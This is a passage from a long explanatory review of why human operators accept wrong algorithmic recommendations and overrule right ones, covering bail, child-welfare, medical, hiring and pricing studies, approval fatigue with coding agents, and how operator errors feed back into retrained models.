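However, passing the test doesn't prove expertise. Students who got help might have done better because the help worked for everyone, or worse because the adviser correctly saw they were in trouble but chose help that didn't work. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't show that advisers gave the right help to the right students. The researchers also lacked the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so they used students' other records to stand in for the information available to an algorithm.

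### Does discretion widen racial gaps or narrow them?

Critics of discretion worry that people will follow a risk score only when it fits their prejudices. A judge might accept a score of 5 for a Black defendant but treat a white defendant with the same score as a 4. Experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen provided early evidence for this. According to Schechtman and colleagues, participants followed risk scores selectively, often in ways that amplified existing biases. Grimon and Mills caution that results from online experiments like these may not carry over to complex public services.

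De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an early study by Alex Albright, which found that the racial gap in bail detention in Kentucky grew after judges received risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Albright (2025) also found that lenient recommendations directly increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, though, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

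In Allegheny County, caseworkers' discretion seems to have reduced racial disparities. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's scores alone would have produced. In an article about the study, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to the present, but a score based on past records may still count it.

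Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the same tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. This is compatible with the earlier finding that workers reduce the tool's disparity, because the two studies use different benchmarks. Rittenhouse compares workers using the tool with workers alone, while the earlier study compares them with the tool alone. If the gap in investigation rates were 12 percentage points when workers decide alone, 15 when the tool decides alone and 8 when workers use the tool, both studies would find a reduction. The size of any improvement is less clear, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities during the tool's first 17 months.

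The Colorado trial also suggests that people and tools can correct each other's errors. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also estimate that relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income families disproportionately, and that the teams prevented this.

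An agency could close the racial gap by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating white families for no good reason, so researchers also need to know what happened to the children. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills detected no rise in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom teams investigated less often, though the numbers were too small to rule one out. Rittenhouse's analysis of wrongly investigated and wrongly dismissed reports suggests that the tool in Allegheny County left both Black and white children better off.

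## Why do people accept wrong recommendations and overrule right ones?

People accept wrong recommendations mainly because checking takes effort and because the tool's answer influences how they judge the case. They overrule right ones because they forgive their own mistakes more easily than the tool's, and because they often never find out whether overruling it was a mistake. An organisation's rewards and punishments can make both errors more common. The same people often make both, since anyone who has trouble telling good advice from bad will accept some wrong recommendations and overrule some right ones.

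### An AI that got worse and worse

People also miss AI errors that are not subtle. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical staff would notice an AI that was failing badly. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. With each recording, they saw two pictures of the sound and the AI's recommendation. They had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests.

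The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine out of ten were right in the first block of ten sounds, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each sound had only two possible answers, so they could have scored 100% in the last block by always rejecting the AI's recommendation. Instead they accepted about 42% of its recommendations.

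The sounds themselves had not become harder. Half of the participants classified each sound once before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. (Committing to an answer first did not, on the whole, protect them from the bad advice.)

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

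A moderate decline is hard to spot in ten cases. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of sounds correctly and her errors are independent of the AI's. In ten cases, she will disagree with an AI that is 90% accurate about 2.6 times on average, and with one that is 60% accurate about 4.4 times. But in about a quarter of blocks of ten, she will disagree with the 90% AI four or more times by chance. Chance can't explain the last block, though, because an AI that is always wrong would contradict her about eight times in ten.

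Participants seem to have blamed themselves for at least some of these disagreements. Their confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. It fell even for the answers they gave before seeing the recommendation, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Trust in the AI fell by about the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement first.

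In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the final drop came from the wrong advice and how much from the confusing pictures. Real faults may also be milder than the one in the experiment, or come and go.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Automation bias can work through anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a figure or answer she has already seen. Even if she checks the case carefully, her estimate may stay too close to the machine's recommendation.

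Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The researchers had expected this of the public but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

An experiment with mammograms shows how strong the pull can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

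| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI gave wrong advice in 30% of the later cases, a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the figures measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often it would mislead them at work.

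Much of this effect may come from receiving advice, whether or not a machine gives it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, and labelled some of the advice as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried.

### Harsh grades from an AI

Teachers in Greece did respond to whether a suggested grade was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the suggestion was too harsh and the fair grade was 8. Others saw one correct answer, so the suggestion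 was too lenient and the fair grade was 2. The researchers assigned the label at random.

Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. When the suggestion was too harsh, the average distance was about 1.4 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

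This was a very easy oversight task, because teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the ticks. Yet their grades were far from the fair one even when the bad suggestion came from a colleague. Anchoring could account for much of that gap, and the AI label adds comparatively little to it. It's unclear how much anchoring contributed, because the experiment had no group of teachers who graded without a suggestion.

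Goulas and colleagues argue that people defer more to a harsh AI because strictness looks like competence, and that teachers who thought the AI able and responsible left its low marks alone. This part of the study is weak. Teachers answered the questions about ability after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the AI's grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its competence.

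The label mattered most among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between the groups are uncertain. On average, the teachers said they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5). Supervisors who ask staff whether they trust the software may therefore learn little about how they will treat its output.

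### When checking costs more than it seems worth

People miss some errors because checking takes effort, and skipping the check can be reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A store manager can check a sum in seconds, but she would have to build another forecast to check a forecast of 400 punnets.

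Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this into a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter has to decide whether each candidate is good enough to interview. The AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes its precision. For good candidates, the scores follow the density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹, which concentrates them near 1 when *a* is large. For bad candidates they follow the mirror image. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that one with score *s* is good is

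*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter gains 1 for a right decision. She can study the application properly, which in the model always reveals the truth but reduces her gain by *C*. She does this only when the AI leaves her unsure, meaning that the probability above lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the score.

Suppose *C* is 0.1, so she studies an application whenever the AI's answer has less than a 90% chance of being right:

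| *a* | Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications she studies | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75.0% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 2% | 99.8% |

Moving from the first AI to the second halves her work but makes her decisions slightly worse. AIs better than the second are accurate enough to make up for her inattention. Her behaviour is reasonable for her, because the effort she saves with the second AI outweighs the accuracy she loses, but the employer, who wanted the best candidates, is worse off.

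This result depends heavily on the assumption that a careful recruiter is never wrong. If she were right only 72% of the time after studying an application, she would do better to skip that step and follow an AI that is right 87.5% of the time. A more accurate AI would then lead to better decisions.

### Recruiters with good and bad AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications for a software post on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so there was a right answer for each. Recruiters received help from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, or had no help. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback, and then judged the 32 applications that counted. Adding the estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without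 AI gives these results:

| AI | Right decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The paper's well-known finding that recruiters did worse with the 85% AI than with the 75% one rests on thin evidence. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* of about 0.5), and the difference in the score that rewards justified confidence is of borderline significance (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06).

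The result for time is much firmer, but it fits the title less well than one might expect. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI took about ten seconds longer per application. The weaker AI seems to have made people more careful.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear again if the experiment were repeated. He points out that recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words more than to the percentages.

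Collins also has a more basic objection. The AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters brought this down to 74%. Even if they never corrected an error, they must have overruled at least one in eight of its right recommendations. On this reading, they relied on the AI too little rather than too much.

### Skills that fade

An operator who relies on a tool for long enough may also lose the ability to catch its errors. In 1983, Bainbridge predicted this for industrial plants. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that finding more adenomas reduces patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death.

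In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who had learned to perform colonoscopies long before their hospitals introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI before and after the tool was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

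The study was observational, and the patients examined before and after were different. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI was the only cause. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of bowel cancer screening, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

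So skill loss is a plausible but not yet established danger. A hospital would also have difficulty noticing it, because the AI's help can hide the decline. The records will show it only if doctors sometimes work without the AI.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Wrong overrides can seem to come from too little trust in the system. The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this problem in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, participants chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, sometimes their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

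Later work in medicine supports this. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, physicians and patients are less tolerant of errors from an AI than from a doctor, and trust drops quickly after an error and is hard to restore. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions cases in which trust fell sharply although the AI was performing within the expected range.

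The supermarket's strawberries show why this is a mistake. With the spread assumed earlier, demand will differ from the forecast of 400 punnets by more than 100 in about one week in five, even if the forecast is as good as possible. A manager who sees one such miss has learned almost nothing about the system. To judge it, she would also need to know how far off her own guess would have been, and she probably didn't write one down.

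Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Sele and Chugunova's participants also mostly preferred a statistical model's forecasts to a person's.

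The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms among people who had seen the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of its errors. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

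An operator's working conditions usually favour aversion to the tool. She has her own opinion, may be an expert, and will see the tool fail over the months.

### Trusting one's own judgement too much

Aversion can't be the whole explanation, because some people overrule tools they have hardly seen fail. The recruiters whose AI was right more than 99% of the time had read that its recommendations were almost always correct, and had tried it on eight applications with feedback. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes.

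Experienced recruiters, if anything, benefited less from the near-perfect AI. It raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 17 for less experienced recruiters, although this gap could be chance. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves. This helped them with the 75% AI, which left them errors to correct, but limited their gains with the near-perfect one.

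People can be overconfident in this way without having a low opinion of the tool. A recruiter can accept that the AI is right 99% of the time and still feel that a particular applicant, who has a degree in physics, is an exception. If the recruiter feels this about one applicant in seven, nearly all of those judgements will be wrong.

Vivid events have a similar effect. The bail judges who became stricter after hearing about a stranger's violent crime were reacting to something with very little relevance to the next defendant. Planners do the same when they change this month's forecast because last month's was badly wrong. People easily recall a single striking case but barely remember the hundreds of ordinary cases in which the tool was right.

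### Operators who never find out

Experience should correct these mistakes if operators can see how their decisions turn out, but often they see only some of the results. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, where a person supervises a machine over many cases and tries to learn which of them is better. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy.

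If she performs the biopsy, the laboratory tells her whether the patient had cancer, and so whether the machine was right. If she doesn't, she learns nothing. The possible disagreements therefore teach her very different amounts:

- The machine advises against a biopsy and she performs one anyway. She finds out who was right.
- The machine advises a biopsy and she decides against it. Neither of them is proved wrong.

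Suppose the second kind of disagreement comes up 50 times a year and the machine is right in 20 of those cases. A doctor who always trusts herself will miss 20 cancers, and she won't know she was wrong until the patients come back. The less she trusts the machine's advice to act, the less evidence she collects about whether that advice is good.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, under some conditions, such a person keeps overruling the machine from time to time and never concludes whether it is better or worse than she is, however many cases she sees. She can also end up wrongly convinced that the machine is better. The result assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly and always does what seems best for the patient in front of her, so wrong overrides can persist for years even among people who are neither vain nor careless.

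The store manager has a milder form of the same problem. If she cuts an order from 380 punnets to 300 and sells out by Friday, she knows demand was at least 300, but she can't tell whether the other 80 would have sold.

Even complete feedback may not correct people's judgement if an AI has already labelled the case. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw how patients fared after an AI had classified them by their sensitivity to a treatment. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. According to DHInsights, the doctors did not notice this and did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. The AI's labels seem to have kept the doctors from learning from the outcomes they saw.

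### What operators gain and lose by overriding

The errors described so far come from attention, memory and belief, but an operator may also accept a recommendation she knows is wrong because overriding it would be bad for her.

McLaughlin and Spiess describe a recommendation as a kind of default that puts people at a disadvantage if they depart from it. In their earlier bail example, a judge who expects extra blame for a bad release against the tool's advice will detain people she believes are safe. Albright's study of bail decisions suggests that recommendations can also reduce blame. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can point to the tool's recommendation to release. Albright thinks this explains why lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in marginal cases.

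Protection from blame can lead a judge to miss a tool's error. Suppose the costs are the same as before, so the right threshold for release is a risk of 20%, but a recommendation to release spares the judge half of the blame. A bad release then feels to her like 2 units of harm instead of 4, and she will release anyone whose risk is below 33%. If a witness tells her something that puts a defendant's risk at 30%, she should overrule the tool and detain him, but she accepts the recommendation.

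Incentives can also produce wrong overrides. A judge facing re-election may dread a headline about a man she released. A bad release then feels like 9 units to her whatever the tool recommends, which lowers her threshold for detention to 10%. If the tool correctly recommends releasing someone with a 15% risk, she will override it and jail him. That mistake won't make the news, because nobody will know that he would have behaved if released.

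Direct evidence that workers are punished for overrides is mostly anecdotal. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), the Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood results. The rules let her override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she could face discipline if she was mistaken. She followed the protocol and drew blood.

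That is one nurse's account, and a hospital may have good reasons for a strict rule about sepsis, where delay can kill. But if a nurse risks discipline for overriding and nothing for complying, the hospital can no longer tell from her compliance whether she agrees.

Smaller burdens work in the same way. A child-protection worker in Allegheny County needs a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" report uninvestigated, and a busy worker may decide not to bother asking. Incentives can also lead people to overrule recommendations. An Amazon manager who holds on to spare workers may be protecting her own area's figures. Telling these people about automation bias or algorithm aversion would not change much, because they are responding sensibly to the rules they work under.

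### One person, both errors

The experiments don't support neatly dividing operators into those who trust machines too much and those who trust them too little.

Participants in the heart-sound experiment trusted the AI too little while it worked and too much after it stopped working properly. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, but participants scored 81%. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its right recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one error. Three blocks later, the same people accepted 42% of its wrong recommendations.

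In the mammogram study, the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected right suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones, though they may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions and then chosen another wrong rating. The very experienced radiologists also rejected nearly one in five right suggestions, but they corrected almost half of the wrong ones.

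People can distrust a piece of advice and still be misled by it. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice misled them anyway. Similarly, the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight, yet double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had.

General appeals for more trust or more scepticism are therefore unlikely to help much. Suppose an operator corrects 20% of a tool's errors and rejects 20% of its right recommendations. If she overrides twice as often after a warning about blind trust, but chooses her overrides no better than before, both figures rise to 40%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy falls from 74% to 58%.

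### Approving what an AI agent does

Many people now face these problems at a much faster pace because they supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The HBS AI Institute has revisited Dell'Acqua's experiment with agents in mind, and asks whether working with a near-perfect AI erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires.

A coding agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

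The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Careful checking is still unlikely, since it takes a long time and rarely finds anything. Suppose an agent asks a programmer for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. If she takes 20 seconds to read each request properly, she will spend more than an hour a day reading, and about five and a half hours for every harmful request she finds. Most weeks she would find at most one, and people are bad at watching for such rare events even when they try.

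In Dell'Acqua's terms, she will read the requests only if she expects to lose more from a harmful one than those five and a half hours. A command that deletes her own afternoon's work might not cause that large a loss. A command that deletes a customer's records would do far more damage, but much of it would fall on the customer, and the two requests may look almost the same on her screen.

Experienced users seem to respond by shifting from approving each step to watching for trouble. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned where the agent tends to go wrong, or given it harder work. The figures count interruptions but not the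 harmful actions that nobody stopped, so they can't show whether experienced users caught a larger or smaller share of the agent's errors.

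## How do operators' errors get into the tool itself?

Operators' errors get into a tool through the data it learns from and the settings it runs on. A tool may learn to imitate people's past decisions, including the bad ones. Its data may include outcomes only for the cases that people approved, or contain entries that operators mistyped or adjusted. Once in use, the tool may also learn from decisions it has influenced. A wrong override can then cause more than one bad order or diagnosis, because the tool may repeat the mistake in every similar case.

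### Learning from what people decided

A model learns from labels, the answers attached to past cases. The easiest label to get is often the decision someone made at the time, such as a manager's order or a recruiter's yes or no. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the decision, whether or not it was a good one.

Suppose a supermarket trains a model on its manager's past strawberry orders. In an ordinary week the best order is 380 punnets. She orders 400 on average, because she hates empty shelves, and her orders vary with a standard deviation of 30 for no good reason. Their average squared distance from the best order is 20² + 30² = 1,300. Trained on many similar weeks, the model always orders her average of 400, so its squared distance is 20² = 400. With the costs from the first section, her orders earn the shop about £8 a week less than the best order would, and the model's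 orders about £2.50 less.

So a model of a person can beat the person. The random variation in her orders averages out, but the 20 extra punnets remain. Adding other managers' orders to the data would help if some of them order too much and others too little, but not if they all order too much because they hate empty shelves.

### Salespeople and the models that copied them

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) tested this idea at an American company that sells aluminium to other businesses. The company has no price list, so salespeople set a price for each quote. The researchers built a separate model of each salesperson from past prices, using facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client's history. They left out whether the client had accepted the price, because they wanted to copy each person's pricing rather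 than find the best price.

The experiment lasted eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. Each salesperson first entered a price. For a random 58% of quotes, an email then showed what that salesperson's own model would have charged, and the salesperson could switch to it. For the rest, the email showed only the original price. Profit was 11% higher on quotes where salespeople saw the model's price, although they moved towards it only 19% of the time. (They moved in the same direction 14% of the time when they couldn't see it.)

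Salespeople were inconsistent partly because they reacted to the previous day's luck. They tended to set lower margins after a day on which many clients had accepted their quotes. Seeing the model's price removed most of this effect.

The working-paper version also includes a simulation in which the models priced every quote. Their prices earned an estimated 4.9% more than the salespeople's, even though the models had no information about what clients had said on the phone. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because it depends on a statistical estimate of how clients would have responded to prices they never saw.

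Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer say their method fixes inconsistency, "but not necessarily systematic inefficiencies of the pricing system". For example, late in the month, salespeople who hadn't yet reached their bonus target priced lower relative to their models than those who had, and earned less per quote ($170 against $206). The original models had no information about bonuses. When the researchers added each salesperson's progress towards the target, the models learned this habit too, and estimated profit fell from $2.5 million to $2.0 million, below the estimated $2.4 million from the salespeople's own prices. The original models therefore did well partly because somebody had decided which habits to leave out.

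A model that pooled information from all the salespeople earned about 1.6% more than the separate models. Pooling can correct one salesperson's odd habits, but not a bad habit that a bonus scheme gives to all of them.

### When random slips make a bias bigger

Operators' random errors tend to cancel out when a model predicts an average, such as an order size of 400 punnets, but they can turn a small bias into a large one when the model has to choose between two answers.

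In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition AI on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets "more sad".

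To find out why, they trained the AI again on other labels with the same slight bias but different amounts of noise:

| Labels | Share of labels that were right | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the AI's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers with a slight bias | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 53% | 100% |

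In the last row, the faces contain no information about the label. The best guess for every set is therefore the slightly more common answer, which the AI always gives. The same could happen in a welfare office whose caseworkers decide hard claims almost at random but refuse 53% of them. A tool that learned from those decisions and always chose the more likely answer might refuse nearly all such claims.

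It would do less damage if it reproduced the caseworkers' proportions and refused about 53%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) supports this in experiments on models that learn from earlier models' output. Retraining could make a model both more useful and more biased, but models that behaved as if they were sampling from their data were often more stable than those that always gave the most likely answer. Few claimants, however, would accept having their claims decided at random.

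### Loans that nobody made

The missing outcomes that made it hard to evaluate bail judges also limit what a tool can learn. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose lending decisions can leave it with data only on approved loans.

Suppose 200 self-employed people apply for a loan. Loan officers read their accounts and approve the 40 soundest, of whom 38 repay. Of the 160 they refuse, 112 would have repaid. If the accounts aren't recorded in the database, a tool trained on the approved loans will estimate that 95% of self-employed applicants repay, when the true figure is 75%. The officers chose well, but they used information the tool lacks, so it will approve too many loans.

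The officers' mistakes can disappear from the data just as easily. If they refuse everyone from one district out of prejudice, the bank will have no repaid loans from that district to prove them wrong. A tool trained only on data about released defendants would have no direct evidence that judges had jailed people who would have behaved if released.

Where people look can also determine what a tool learns. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof by Ensign and others about a city that sends police to each area in proportion to the crime they find there. More patrols find more crime, which brings more patrols, until the whole force is in an area that had only slightly more crime at the start. Real police forces also respond to calls from the public, which should weaken the effect.

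### What operators type in

Random errors in a tool's inputs do a different kind of harm from random errors in its labels. If nurses sometimes mistype patients' weights, the link between weight and the right dose will look weaker than it is, so the tool will give weight too little importance. Collecting more data with the same kind of errors won't fix this. In a simple model with one input, if the variance of the errors is a quarter of the true variance between patients, the tool will learn only 80% of the real effect. Guesses cause a similar problem, for example when a clerk fills in a compulsory field by picking the first option on the list.

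Operators can also enter false information to get the output they want. Suppose the strawberry forecast has a box for local events, and the manager notices that ticking it raises the recommended order. She starts to tick it whenever the recommendation looks low. A street festival adds 150 punnets to demand, but only one in five of the ticked weeks has one. Demand in the ticked weeks therefore averages only 30 punnets above normal, and the system learns that a local event adds 30. When the next festival comes, it forecasts 430 punnets instead of 550. The manager will probably conclude that the system can't forecast demand during festivals.

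Head office will find this harder to spot than an override, because the manager approves every order and so appears, from the records, to have come to trust the system.

Some managers at Amazon reportedly edited time records to conceal hours. A staffing tool trained on such records would underestimate how much labour the work needs. Operators' habits can also persist in a tool's settings. Zara's managers used to merge price categories to save themselves work, and a tool can't set different prices for products that share a category. Hospital staff who are tired of alarms may raise the risk threshold that triggers them and leave it there long after the model has improved.

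### Overrides that count as corrections

Once a tool is in use, its owner may treat each final decision as the right answer and retrain on it. The operator from the 1,000-case example, whose tool is 90% accurate, would then supply these labels:

| What the operator did | Cases | What the label teaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a right recommendation | 810 | The right answer |
| Approved a wrong recommendation | 50 | The tool's own error |
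| Overrode a wrong recommendation | 50 | The right answer |
| Overrode a right recommendation | 90 | The operator's error |

Only 860 of the 1,000 labels are right, so the tool would be training on labels less accurate than its own output. A company that retrained it only on the overrides, assuming they were corrections, would get even worse results, because 90 of the 140 overrides are wrong.

How much harm this does depends on whether the errors form a pattern. If the 90 wrong overrides have nothing in common, the tool may learn little from them. Suppose instead that they all concern one type of case, such as job applicants with a gap in their careers. The tool was right about all 120 of these applicants, but the operator overrode it in 90 cases, so three-quarters of the labels for this group are now wrong. If the retrained tool picks the most common label for this group, it will get all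 120 wrong, and its overall accuracy will fall from 90% to 78% if nothing else changes.

The company may well think that the tool has improved, because its accuracy, measured against the operator's final decisions, has risen from 86% to 92%. The new version matches her decisions in 920 cases, up from 860, because it now treats career gaps as she does.

The harm from the 50 missed errors is harder to see, because each one appears to confirm that the tool was right. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) warns that if experts who label medical notes rely too much on a model's suggestions, the model gets its own output back as training data and becomes more confident in its mistakes.

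The system can learn the wrong thing even from a good override. If the manager orders 530 punnets of strawberries because of a festival that isn't in the data, the system may learn that an ordinary week needs more.

### Predictions that come true, and predictions that prevent themselves

In medicine, a decision can change the outcome as well as the label. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. The records can't show whether the machine had meanwhile improved enough to save some of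 the group, because none of them received it.

Operators' correct decisions can also introduce errors into the tool. Suppose a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, and doctors treat her in time to prevent it. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate. If the hospital retrains the model on such records, the model may learn that patients like her are safe.

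In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). (Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model classifies correctly.) Models also interfered with each other, and a new model for deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that the models' own success undermined them, because they changed the care that patients received.

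Adam and colleagues simulated the harmful loop, in which a false alarm comes true because doctors stop trying to save the patient. They trained models on intensive-care records from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, and retrained them every year until 2019. In the worst case, they assumed every false alarm became a recorded death. The models got worse over the years, although the labels they had corrupted could make them seem stable or even better. When the false-alarm rate was 20%, complex neural networks got worse much faster than a simple statistical model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

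The threshold for an alarm also mattered. Engineers often choose it to maximise a score that rewards both catching real cases and avoiding false alarms. In these records, this gave a false-alarm rate of 19%. A more cautious threshold, with a rate of 9%, had a worse initial score but gave better results on average after 2002. A hospital that picks the threshold with the best initial score may therefore get worse results once the tool is retrained.

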